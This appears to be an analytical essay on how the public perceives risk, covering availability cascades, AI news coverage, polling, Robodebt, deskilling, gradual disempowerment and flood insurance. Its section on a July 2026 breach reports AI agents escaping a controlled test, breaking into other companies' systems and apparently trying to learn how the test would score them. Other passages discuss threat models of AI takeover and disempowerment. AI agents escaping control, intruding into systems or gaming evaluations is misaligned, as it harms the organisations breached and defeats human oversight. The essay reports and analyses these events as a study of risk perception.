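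People then act on what they have heard, with secondary effects such as lost customers, lower house prices, new regulations, and distrust that spreads from one company to its whole industry. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it led to costly new rules for every American reactor. The people and organizations that pass on news of a risk can also play it down until hardly anyone reacts.

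Critics answered in the same journal. Steve Rayner objected that the radio comparison implies a true signal, presumably the experts' estimate, which the public then distorts. Arie Rip worried that researchers would use the model only to study risks they already thought exaggerated. The model is also hard to refute, because whether or not alarm grows, its users can explain the result by saying that the stations strengthened or weakened the signal. Testing it requires measuring the coverage and the public's reaction separately.

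### Claims that gain strength from repetition

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how claims spread between people. In an availability cascade, someone voices a claim and others repeat it. The repetition makes the claim easier to recall and so more plausible, which leads to more repetition. Some people join in for informational reasons, inferring from what others say that the claim is probably true. Others have reputational reasons. They have doubts but keep quiet or repeat the claim because disagreeing would make them look callous or foolish.

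The informational motive alone can mislead a crowd of sensible people. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. People speak in turn, and each has one private clue that is right two times in three. Each hears what the earlier speakers concluded but not what their clues were, and anyone left at exactly 50% tosses a coin. If the first two speakers say the claim is true, the odds that it is true are

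2 × 1.25 = 2.5

The first speaker's endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, but the second's multiplies them by only 1.25, because she may only have tossed a coin. A third speaker whose own clue points against the claim halves the odds from 2.5 to 1.25, which still favors the claim, so she endorses it too. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand people can end up agreeing on a claim that has only a 71% chance of being true. If the claim is false, the first two speakers will still both endorse it 22% of the time. If all thousand had described their own clues, they would have been practically certain of the answer.

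Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who start cascades on purpose. Their examples include the campaign over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. Residents won an evacuation and helped bring about a national clean-up law, though Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to health was weak. They accept that some cascades do good by drawing attention to a real danger. A company can also start a cascade to promote a product.

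The main difficulty is telling a cascade from justified learning. If a bridge is unsafe, reports of cracks will also spread from person to person and convince more people. Calling this a cascade can be little more than a way of disagreeing with the belief. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues made a related objection to Sunstein's work in 2006. They argued that he was too quick to treat people's fears as errors, when those fears often express their values, such as how much they trust business or government.

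Repeated news coverage can mislead readers who treat each report as new evidence. Suppose that the first report of an AI incident correctly raises a reader's confidence that AI is dangerous from 20% to 33%. She then reads ten more articles that repeat the same facts. If she treats each one as weak new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, her confidence rises to 56%. The repeated articles don't justify that increase, though reports of ten separate incidents could justify it or a much larger one.

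### What AI news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 20,935 articles that described an effect of AI, of which 12,385 (59%) mentioned at least one harm. The model then sorted the harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. The model's sorting closely matched the researchers' own on 300 examples.

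| Domain of risk | Share of the 12,385 articles | Highest country | Lowest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36% | South Africa, 45% | Israel, 25% |
| Malicious use | 33% | Australia, 39% | United States, 31% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | Israel, 26% | India, 16% |
| Safety failures and limitations | 19% | Israel, 21% | Australia, 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | Australia, 22% | Israel, 15% |
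| Privacy and security | 15% | Israel, 19% | United States, 14% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control over decisions | 9% | United Kingdom, 11% | Israel, 6% |

An article can cover several domains, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The figures for Israel and South Africa rest on fewer than 300 articles each, and the differences between countries on privacy could be due to chance.

The order of risk domains in the news differs from the order in the MIT list. Misinformation ranks last of the seven domains in the documents behind that list (46% mention it), but is roughly level with safety failures in the news. Malicious use ranks third in the documents (71%) and second in the news. The percentages aren't comparable, because a document that classifies AI risks will mention most of them, while the average article covers one or two. The MIT list also counts what researchers write about,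 so a domain that ranks high on it isn't necessarily more dangerous. The comparison shows only that someone who relies on the news will have different examples in mind from someone who reads the research.

Readers of different American outlets will also have different examples in mind. Right-wing outlets covered malicious use in 43% of their articles about AI harms and discrimination in 36%, both higher shares than in any other group of outlets. Some of these articles complained that AI systems were biased against conservatives, while the left-wing outlets' articles on discrimination included one about a pregnant Black woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Two people who both worry about "AI bias" may therefore be thinking of very different kinds of bias. On safety failures, right-wing outlets focused on the possible extinction of humanity and left-wing ones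 on chatbots whose guardrails broke easily.

Allaham and colleagues could read only free online articles, and they counted an article on an inside page the same as a lead story. Their sample also ends almost two years before AI agents breaking into companies became news.

### The July breach and the September warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and neither company knew at first. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

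In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the breach was a strong signal because it was dramatic, it resembled films that most people had seen, and further disclosures kept up the volume of information. The stations that relayed it kept some parts and lost others. When METR reported in August on how the agents had behaved, AFP's headline was *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*. The headline was too short to include METR's finding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them. Other stations tried to weaken the signal, as when President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". The secondary effects included pauses in training at OpenAI and a voluntary safety agreement between the White House and six companies.

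The events of September look more like Kuran and Sunstein's model. A researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly, saying that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Then the heads of several AI companies, one after another, called for slower AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of the companies' appeals. Someone who hears these warnings has good reason to take the danger more seriously, since they come from people who know more about AI. But those people know one another's arguments, and some of them work together, so three warnings may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

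Outsiders can't know the motives of the people who gave these warnings. An executive who endorses a rival's appeal may agree with it, or may not want to look reckless. He may also like the idea that his products are powerful enough to be frightening, or hope for rules that smaller competitors can't afford. A resignation is more convincing because the person gives something up. NDTV reported that the researcher left before his shares in Anthropic vested, which is evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

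The breaches are better evidence than any of the warnings. They were separate events at two companies, and each showed something that many people had thought unlikely. People who became alarmed because of the breaches were learning from them, and a cascade could at most have added to that alarm.

### What the polls registered

The best evidence of a change in public opinion comes from the same pollster asking the same question before and after. The table gives four examples. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The March Quinnipiac figures come from Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), and the other Quinnipiac figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

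| Statement | Earlier share agreeing | Later share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September 2026, 1,277 adults |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults | 53%, released 30 September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos) | Roughly the same as later, August 2025 | 62%, 30 September–5 October 2026, 3,526 registered voters |
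| The government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, 30 September–5 October 2026, 3,526 registered voters |

The rise from 36% to 39% is too small to rely on. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

so the true change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. Two such polls would differ by at least three points about one time in six even if nobody had changed their mind. Since the August poll also came after the breach, the comparison can test only the effect of later events, such as the September warnings.

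The 39% was also the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. A record in such a short series means little. If there had been one poll a month and opinion had stayed level, the seventh would have had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest. But on 22 September the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 ran a Reuters story headlined *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

Poll results can turn into stronger claims when people describe them. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser, writing for Our World in Data, adds these together and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a reasonable guess, but someone can be somewhat concerned about something that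 "could potentially" happen without having much of a belief about it.

Other questions on the same subject gave very different figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June, before the breach, thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A report comparing these figures could describe a six-point rise over the summer, but the questions were worded differently, and the first poll covered only registered voters while the second covered all adults.

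The same mistake can make concern appear to fall. In May, 71% of Americans told Economist/YouGov that AI was developing too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll published in October, the figure was 64% (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The breach and the warnings are unlikely to have reassured anyone, so the drop probably arose because the pollsters recruited different people and offered them different answers.

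There is some evidence that concern did rise. YouGov titled its report on a survey of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The share of voters who objected to AI choosing military targets was also eight points higher than a year earlier, a change too large to be chance if the earlier poll was of roughly similar size. But that question has little to do with the breach, and views on it may have changed for reasons to do with war. On the question closest to the breach, whether AI could get out of control, about the same share of voters agreed as a year earlier.

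The availability heuristic predicts a larger effect than this. One explanation is that many people were already worried and so had little to learn. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021 the ratio was about two to one. Most of that change came before the breach. Also, a question that offers only "concerned" or "excited" can't detect a shift from worried to very worried.

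The breach may have changed which dangers people thought of, more than how worried they were. In the October poll by ABC and its partners, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. No poll had asked the same question before July, so the summer's news may not be the reason for the high figure. The concern was also justified, since the breach had just shown that such hacking was possible. Quinnipiac's poll suggests that the news had less influence. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, though the latter had been the story of the summer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found a similar pattern. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about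 how people would use them. Most wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

Party made a bigger difference than any event. In October 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. Everyone had access to the same facts about the breach, so the gap must come from what people already thought, whom they trust or what their friends would think of them. Kahan and colleagues' objection fits this well. So does the reputational half of Kuran and Sunstein's model, since people whose friends support the president risk more disapproval if they voice a fear he has called a hoax. An anonymous online survey should weaken that pressure but may not remove it.

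Concern had not faded by mid-October, about three months after the breach and one month after the resignation. In the ABC poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. That was still the most recent poll in Roser's comparison of surveys, published on 16 November. There is no evidence yet on whether concern outlasted the news coverage, but it had barely risen, so there is little reason to expect it to fall.

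### When enthusiasm spreads

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 started a similar process with good news. For *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 items about language models and health from the next two years, including news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts. The tone was generally positive and became more so. Most items described isolated cases, such as one person's good experience, with little about how the systems work or how they might affect health care as a whole. Those that mentioned risks usually focused on wrong answers, and few of them explained that the models generate text instead of looking it up.

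News articles and press releases more often gave the wider context, while posts on TikTok and Reddit focused more on mental health and personal needs and less on risks. A TikTok user could have seen dozens of people whom a chatbot had helped and none whom it had harmed. That doesn't prove the coverage was too positive, because nobody knows what the right balance would have been, and language models may well have helped more people than they harmed.

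Stock prices give a clearer answer because they can fall back. In January 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the online publisher BuzzFeed planned to use OpenAI's technology for quizzes and other content. BuzzFeed's shares more than doubled that day. Any competitor could have bought the same technology, so the plan is very unlikely to have doubled the company's value. But traders could see one another buying, and each purchase made the next look sensible, much as in the example of the thousand speakers. By the end of April, when BuzzFeed was closing its news division, the shares had fallen below their price before the report. The closure and other bad news explain some of that fall, but they don't explain why the shares had risen so quickly.

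Cheerful coverage did not make Americans enthusiastic about AI during these years. They became more familiar with it, and Zhou and colleagues cite research in which Americans increasingly saw AI as warm and competent. But over roughly the same period, Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people rose from two to one to more than five to one. Health is only one subject, and good news about it had to compete with stories about jobs, fraud and fake videos. Three months of frightening coverage in 2026 made the public only slightly more frightened, if at all.

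Researchers who study news coverage have long argued that repetition affects how much people think about a subject more than what they think of it, and this may be true of AI. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's June poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27% expected it to end humanity. By October, Reuters was calling AI a significant issue in the congressional elections. Pollsters could test the idea by repeating the June questions. If the share naming AI had risen from 6% to 20% while the share expecting extinction stayed near 27%, the summer's news would have changed people's priorities without changing their forecasts.

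## Risks that have no memorable example

News coverage can make an event easy to recall, but some harms produce no event to report. A harm may be so gradual that no particular day is newsworthy, as when people slowly lose a skill they have stopped practising. It may be spread so thinly that each victim loses too little to interest a reporter. Or it may never have happened, so nobody can remember an example. People who judge danger by the examples they can recall will tend to neglect all of these risks.

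Both present and future harms from AI can lack memorable examples, although people who debate which deserve more attention sometimes assume this is true only of present harms. Unfair automated decisions often go unnoticed. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to remember it if it did. Films can make extinction seem likely by giving people a picture of it, but they aren't real examples. People on both sides therefore have some reason to complain that the danger they care about is neglected.

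### Letters to 381,000 people

The Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019, according to APSC's *Part A*, an official account. The scheme was automated but very simple, with no machine learning. A computer checked the income that welfare recipients had reported against the tax office's records, using income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

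Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in six months of work, then spends six months on benefits and truthfully reports earning nothing. A computer averages her income over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight, and counts that as income for the months she was on benefits. She then gets a bill for money she doesn't owe.

The department had compared such records for years, but staff had checked only the most suspicious files by hand, about 20,000 a year, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). Robodebt wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). That is an average of nearly $2,000 each, a serious loss for someone on benefits but not a news story. Each letter went to a private address, and the recipient could easily have thought the mistake was her own.

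Robodebt nevertheless became news fairly quickly. Its online system went live in September 2016, and by January 2017 Australian newspapers were reporting many complaints. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's report, NACC (2026), has a chapter on the department's response to the "media storm". Yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. According to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*, the first class action began in November 2019 and was settled a year later, when the government agreed to repay $751 million plus $112 million in interest. A royal commission reported in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began.

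Public neglect explains only part of this delay. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". Newspapers could report wrong bills in 2017, but a wrong bill looks like an error the department can correct. Readers who remembered a few such cases still didn't know that the whole method was unlawful, or how many people it affected.

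A similar story took longer to come out in the Netherlands. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that applicants who weren't Dutch citizens received higher risk scores. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications and could demand a family's entire benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. They wrongly accused some 26,000 parents of fraud, and many of these families owed tens of thousands of euros. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws widely publicized the affair in September 2018, about five years after the model came into use, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The model was only one cause of the harm, along with harsh repayment rules and overzealous officials.

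These Dutch families lost far more than most Robodebt victims, but they too were scattered, and many didn't know others were in the same position. In both countries the victims at least had a letter to show a journalist or a lawyer. When a computer program rejects a job application, the applicant may never learn that a program was involved.

### Skills that fade

Loss of skill is harder to notice because the people losing it may feel no different. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help spot precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

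That is six fewer patients in every hundred, and none of the six would know that a doctor had missed something. A doctor who compared her own last 100 patients with 100 from before wouldn't learn much, because chance alone would produce a difference of six points or more about a third of the time. The researchers could see the drop because they had about 1,400 examinations. They didn't randomise anything, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain some or all of the drop.

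Skills can also disappear because people never learn them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this anticipatory disinvestment. If a company expects AI to take over a task in five years, it has less reason to train people to do it now. Fewer people can then do the task, which gives the company another reason to automate it. This could happen even if the AI turned out worse than expected. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how much training companies have cut.

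Loss of ability is hard to measure partly because relying on a machine isn't always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference to an AI as harmless as long as the person can still perceive her situation accurately, judge what she values and act on it. The records of two people who follow a chatbot's advice about a divorce may look identical even if only one of them could have managed without it.

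### Disempowerment without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies and governments mostly serve people because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues say people overlook how much of their influence comes from being needed, because "we have never seen its absence".

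If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, companies that insist on employing people will lose business to those that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from rival states. Both would then depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. These changes could also reinforce each other. For example, a company that had replaced its workers could spend some of the profits lobbying for laws that made it easier to replace more. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to secure even food and shelter.

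The gradual loss of human influence to AI has no memorable example because it would happen slowly and has never happened before. The economy might grow quickly and crime might fall while people's influence shrank, so the usual statistics would look reassuring. The closest precedent Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which funds itself with oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens, but they still need people to run them.

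One reply is that a slow danger leaves time to deal with it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, argues that people will understand the problem much better once it starts and may have AI to help solve it. The notes also argue that people would still own companies and land, so they would receive the income from AI. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, most people might lose power, but the owners would keep theirs. A guess in the notes is that everybody losing power despite obedient AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

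Time helps only if people notice the danger and can still do something about it. Australians noticed Robodebt within months of its online launch, and it did end, but that took almost three years even with a free press and independent courts. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments' ability to respond would decline, because each decision that bypasses people leaves them with less of the expertise they need to challenge the next one. If so, people could become less able to act on a problem even as evidence of it accumulated.

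*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route to disaster, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk accumulative and compares it to climate change, where each emission seems minor. Most writers on the subject have instead imagined what she calls a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system wiping out humanity.

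Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to manage. After the collapse, people would probably remember the shock that triggered it, perhaps a blackout or a bank failure, and might blame that alone.

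Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also strike, protest, vote and pass laws, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. If he is right, gradual dangers may not go unnoticed.

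Jedlička's objection is strong against a forecast of smooth decline, but it is weaker against Kasirzadeh than he suggests, because her diagram allows for temporary recoveries within a general downward trend. Opposition also usually needs a definite target. Workers can strike over a round of layoffs, but it is much harder to organise a strike over jobs that companies never advertised. Jedlička offers historical comparisons but does not estimate how often opposition succeeds.

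### The worst flood anyone remembers

Robert Kates's flood-plain managers, interviewed in the early 1960s, worried only about losses as large as those in the floods they had lived through. Suppose that the climate is stable and each year's worst flood is independent of the others. The worst flood in a run of years is then equally likely to come in any of them, so the chance that the next m years will bring a flood worse than any in the past n is

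m ÷ (n + m)

A manager with ten years' experience who builds a warehouse to last 40 years has an 80% chance (40 ÷ 50) of seeing a worse flood than any she has known.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied Kates's finding to global catastrophes in his 2008 chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He argued that people treat small hazards as an upper limit instead of extrapolating from them to large ones. Protection against small hazards can make this worse. Once a levee stops ordinary floods, people feel safe enough to build behind it, and a flood that overtops it does much more damage. He expected people to underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

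AI developers who fix everyday failures could have a similar effect. Users of a tool that rarely makes mistakes get few reminders that it could make a serious one. The formula would also be too optimistic for AI, because it assumes that conditions stay the same, and AI systems are becoming more capable. For the same reason, years without a catastrophe caused by weaker systems are weak evidence about stronger ones that could cause one. As Kasirzadeh notes, numerical estimates depend on data, which are scarce for unprecedented risks.

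None of this shows that an AI catastrophe is likely. Most imaginable disasters never happen. The lack of examples means only that we can't judge the likelihood from memory.

Yudkowsky's prediction also seems to conflict with the polls, since most American voters already think AI could get out of control and endanger humanity. People can evidently worry about something that has never happened, perhaps because films have helped them imagine it. But Kates was describing what people thought worth preparing for, and few people seem willing to act on their worry about AI. In the June poll, far more voters expected AI to end humanity than named AI among their most important issues.

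*From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations, argues that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public campaigning. Its possible explanations include that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have seen nothing like the danger in their own lives. It says concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs. The think tank wants to mobilise the public, so it has an interest in which messages work, but its claim fits Yudkowsky's prediction better than the polls do.

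### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because writers have told vivid stories about it, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

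Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence make people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant.

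The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings. Blanks mark questions for which the article reports no result.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

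Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 effects remained significant. Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing it, and in one experiment also more capable of causing immediate harm.

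The 0.42-point drop is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction from a single reading is probably small. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

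The experiments measured opinions after one reading, so they can't show what years of coverage might do. The ratings in the table also let people become more worried about everything at once, whereas newspaper space and legislative time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The immediate harms in the experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses, all of which already appear often in AI news. Warnings of extinction might have more effect on concern about something people rarely read about, such as a gradual loss of skill.

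People may also miss a danger that nobody has named for them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students to rate AI risks that were described explicitly and to judge the risk in scenarios where they had to spot it themselves. The students were much more concerned about the explicit risks. Those specialising in AI were more aware of the explicit risks but recognised less risk in the scenarios, and they were more willing to adopt the technology.

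A student who can name algorithmic bias as a danger may therefore fail to see it in a description of a hiring system. But the scenarios may have described milder dangers than the list did, and 139 students are a small sample. Unlike people who received Robodebt letters in 2016, the students at least had a description to read.

### What incident databases leave out

Several organisations now collect reports of AI incidents, but these collections are an imperfect remedy for unreliable memories. The best-known ones rely mostly on the news, so they usually miss harms that the news doesn't cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, say that these databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic or widely spread harms.

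Some of the gap comes from how the databases define an incident. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two of them define it as a single event, and one of those specifies that it must be sudden. Harms that build up over months or years, such as a decline in critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, also had difficulty capturing emotional dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce anything to report.

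*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that people submit only a very small fraction of media-reported incidents to the AI Incident Database, almost all of them from English-language sources. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor guide to how much attention it received, because it depends on the volunteers, one of whom said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which used 1,901 incidents to check what companies tell investors, warns that large English-speaking companies are over-represented.

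The number of recorded incidents can therefore change for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a tool three times as much as before, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and reporters record twice the share of harms. The recorded count triples (3 × ½ × 2) although each use has become safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that the share recorded will rise when AI attracts public attention and fall as AI becomes routine and each incident seems less newsworthy. If nobody records a type of harm, its count is zero, however many people it affects.

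Incident counts also give a harm to one person the same weight as a harm to thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individuals and three were about safety tests, so nearly all the cases must have come from the other three, which were broader accounts. One of these drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. Without such statements, the total for 2025 would have been a tiny fraction of the estimate, though just as many people would have been at risk.

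New laws will fill little of this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports, and Mengesha and colleagues think its definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply only to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over AI. A hospital whose doctors had gradually become worse at finding tumours would probably have nothing to report under any of these laws.

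## How precautions rise and fade after a disaster

Precautions against a danger may not last, even when the danger has a memorable example. American flood insurance is a good place to study this. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood, so a jump in sales probably means that people now think a flood is more likely.

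### Nine years of extra insurance

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked insurance in American communities from 1990 to 2007, when presidents declared disasters over 643 floods. He used an event study, which lines communities up by the number of years before or after their own flood instead of by calendar year. For each community and year, he estimated

ln(policies per person) = Σ β(τ) × W(τ) + community effect + state-and-year effect + error

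Here W(τ) is 1 if a flood hit the community τ years earlier and 0 otherwise, and a negative τ means the flood is still to come. Each β(τ) is roughly the percentage change in insurance between the year before a flood and τ years after it. The community effect removes lasting differences between communities, such as being on a river, and the state-and-year effect removes anything that changed sales across the whole state that year. The comparison is fair if the timing of floods within a community is random.

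The number of flood insurance policies was flat in the years before a flood, as expected if the floods caused the later changes. It rose 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the year after at 9% above its earlier level, so a town with 200 policies would have gone to about 218. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Less costly floods had the same effect as costlier ones, and when a second flood hit the same community, the number of policies rose and fell again.

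People also bought more flood insurance in communities that didn't flood but shared a local television market with one that did. The rise was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted about six years. Distance within the market made no difference, though some markets are large (the Minneapolis market stretches more than 400 miles). People also didn't respond more when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, which should have made its flood more informative. Stations in markets that had a major flood aired more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Viewers apparently responded to the coverage without considering what the flood implied about their own homes.

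Later research confirms that the rise in flood insurance after a disaster fades, but differs on how long this takes. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, looked only at places where insurance is voluntary. They found that adoption rose 7% in the year after a declared disaster and that the effect was gone after five years. The rise was much larger if there had also been a flood the year before, and shorter-lived in inland states. Gallagher used county records going back to 1980 and found that the effect took about 15 years to disappear, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016).

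### A memory that loses a fifth each year

Gallagher wanted to know whether homeowners who follow Bayes' rule could behave like this. In his model, a homeowner's estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

(S + α) ÷ (T + α + β)

where S is the number of floods she remembers and T is the number of years she remembers. The constants α and β stand for what she believed at the start. If α is 1 and β is 99, her starting belief is worth a record of one flood in 100 years.

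With perfect memory, every past year counts as 1. With forgetting, a year that is k years old counts as δ^k, where δ is less than 1. If δ is 0.8, a flood counts as 1 when it happens, 0.33 after five years and 0.11 after ten. Dry years fade too, so T, the weighted total of a resident's years, never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5, however long she has lived there.

Take a homeowner with 50 years of records and one flood, 30 years ago. The river then floods again.

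| Time | Judged yearly risk, δ = 0.8 | Judged yearly risk, perfect memory |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the flood | 0.95% | 1.33% |
| Just after | 1.9% | 1.99% |
| Five years on | 1.3% | 1.92% |
| Ten years on | 1.05% | 1.86% |

The forgetful homeowner's estimate doubles, from (0 + 1) ÷ 105 to (1 + 1) ÷ 105, and then the increase halves about every three years. With perfect memory, the estimate rises by half and barely falls, because ten dry years add little to a stock of 150. The weight of 0.8 is only an illustration. When Gallagher fitted the model to insurance records, the jump predicted with perfect memory was generally too small and the decline too slow, and the best fit always included some forgetting.

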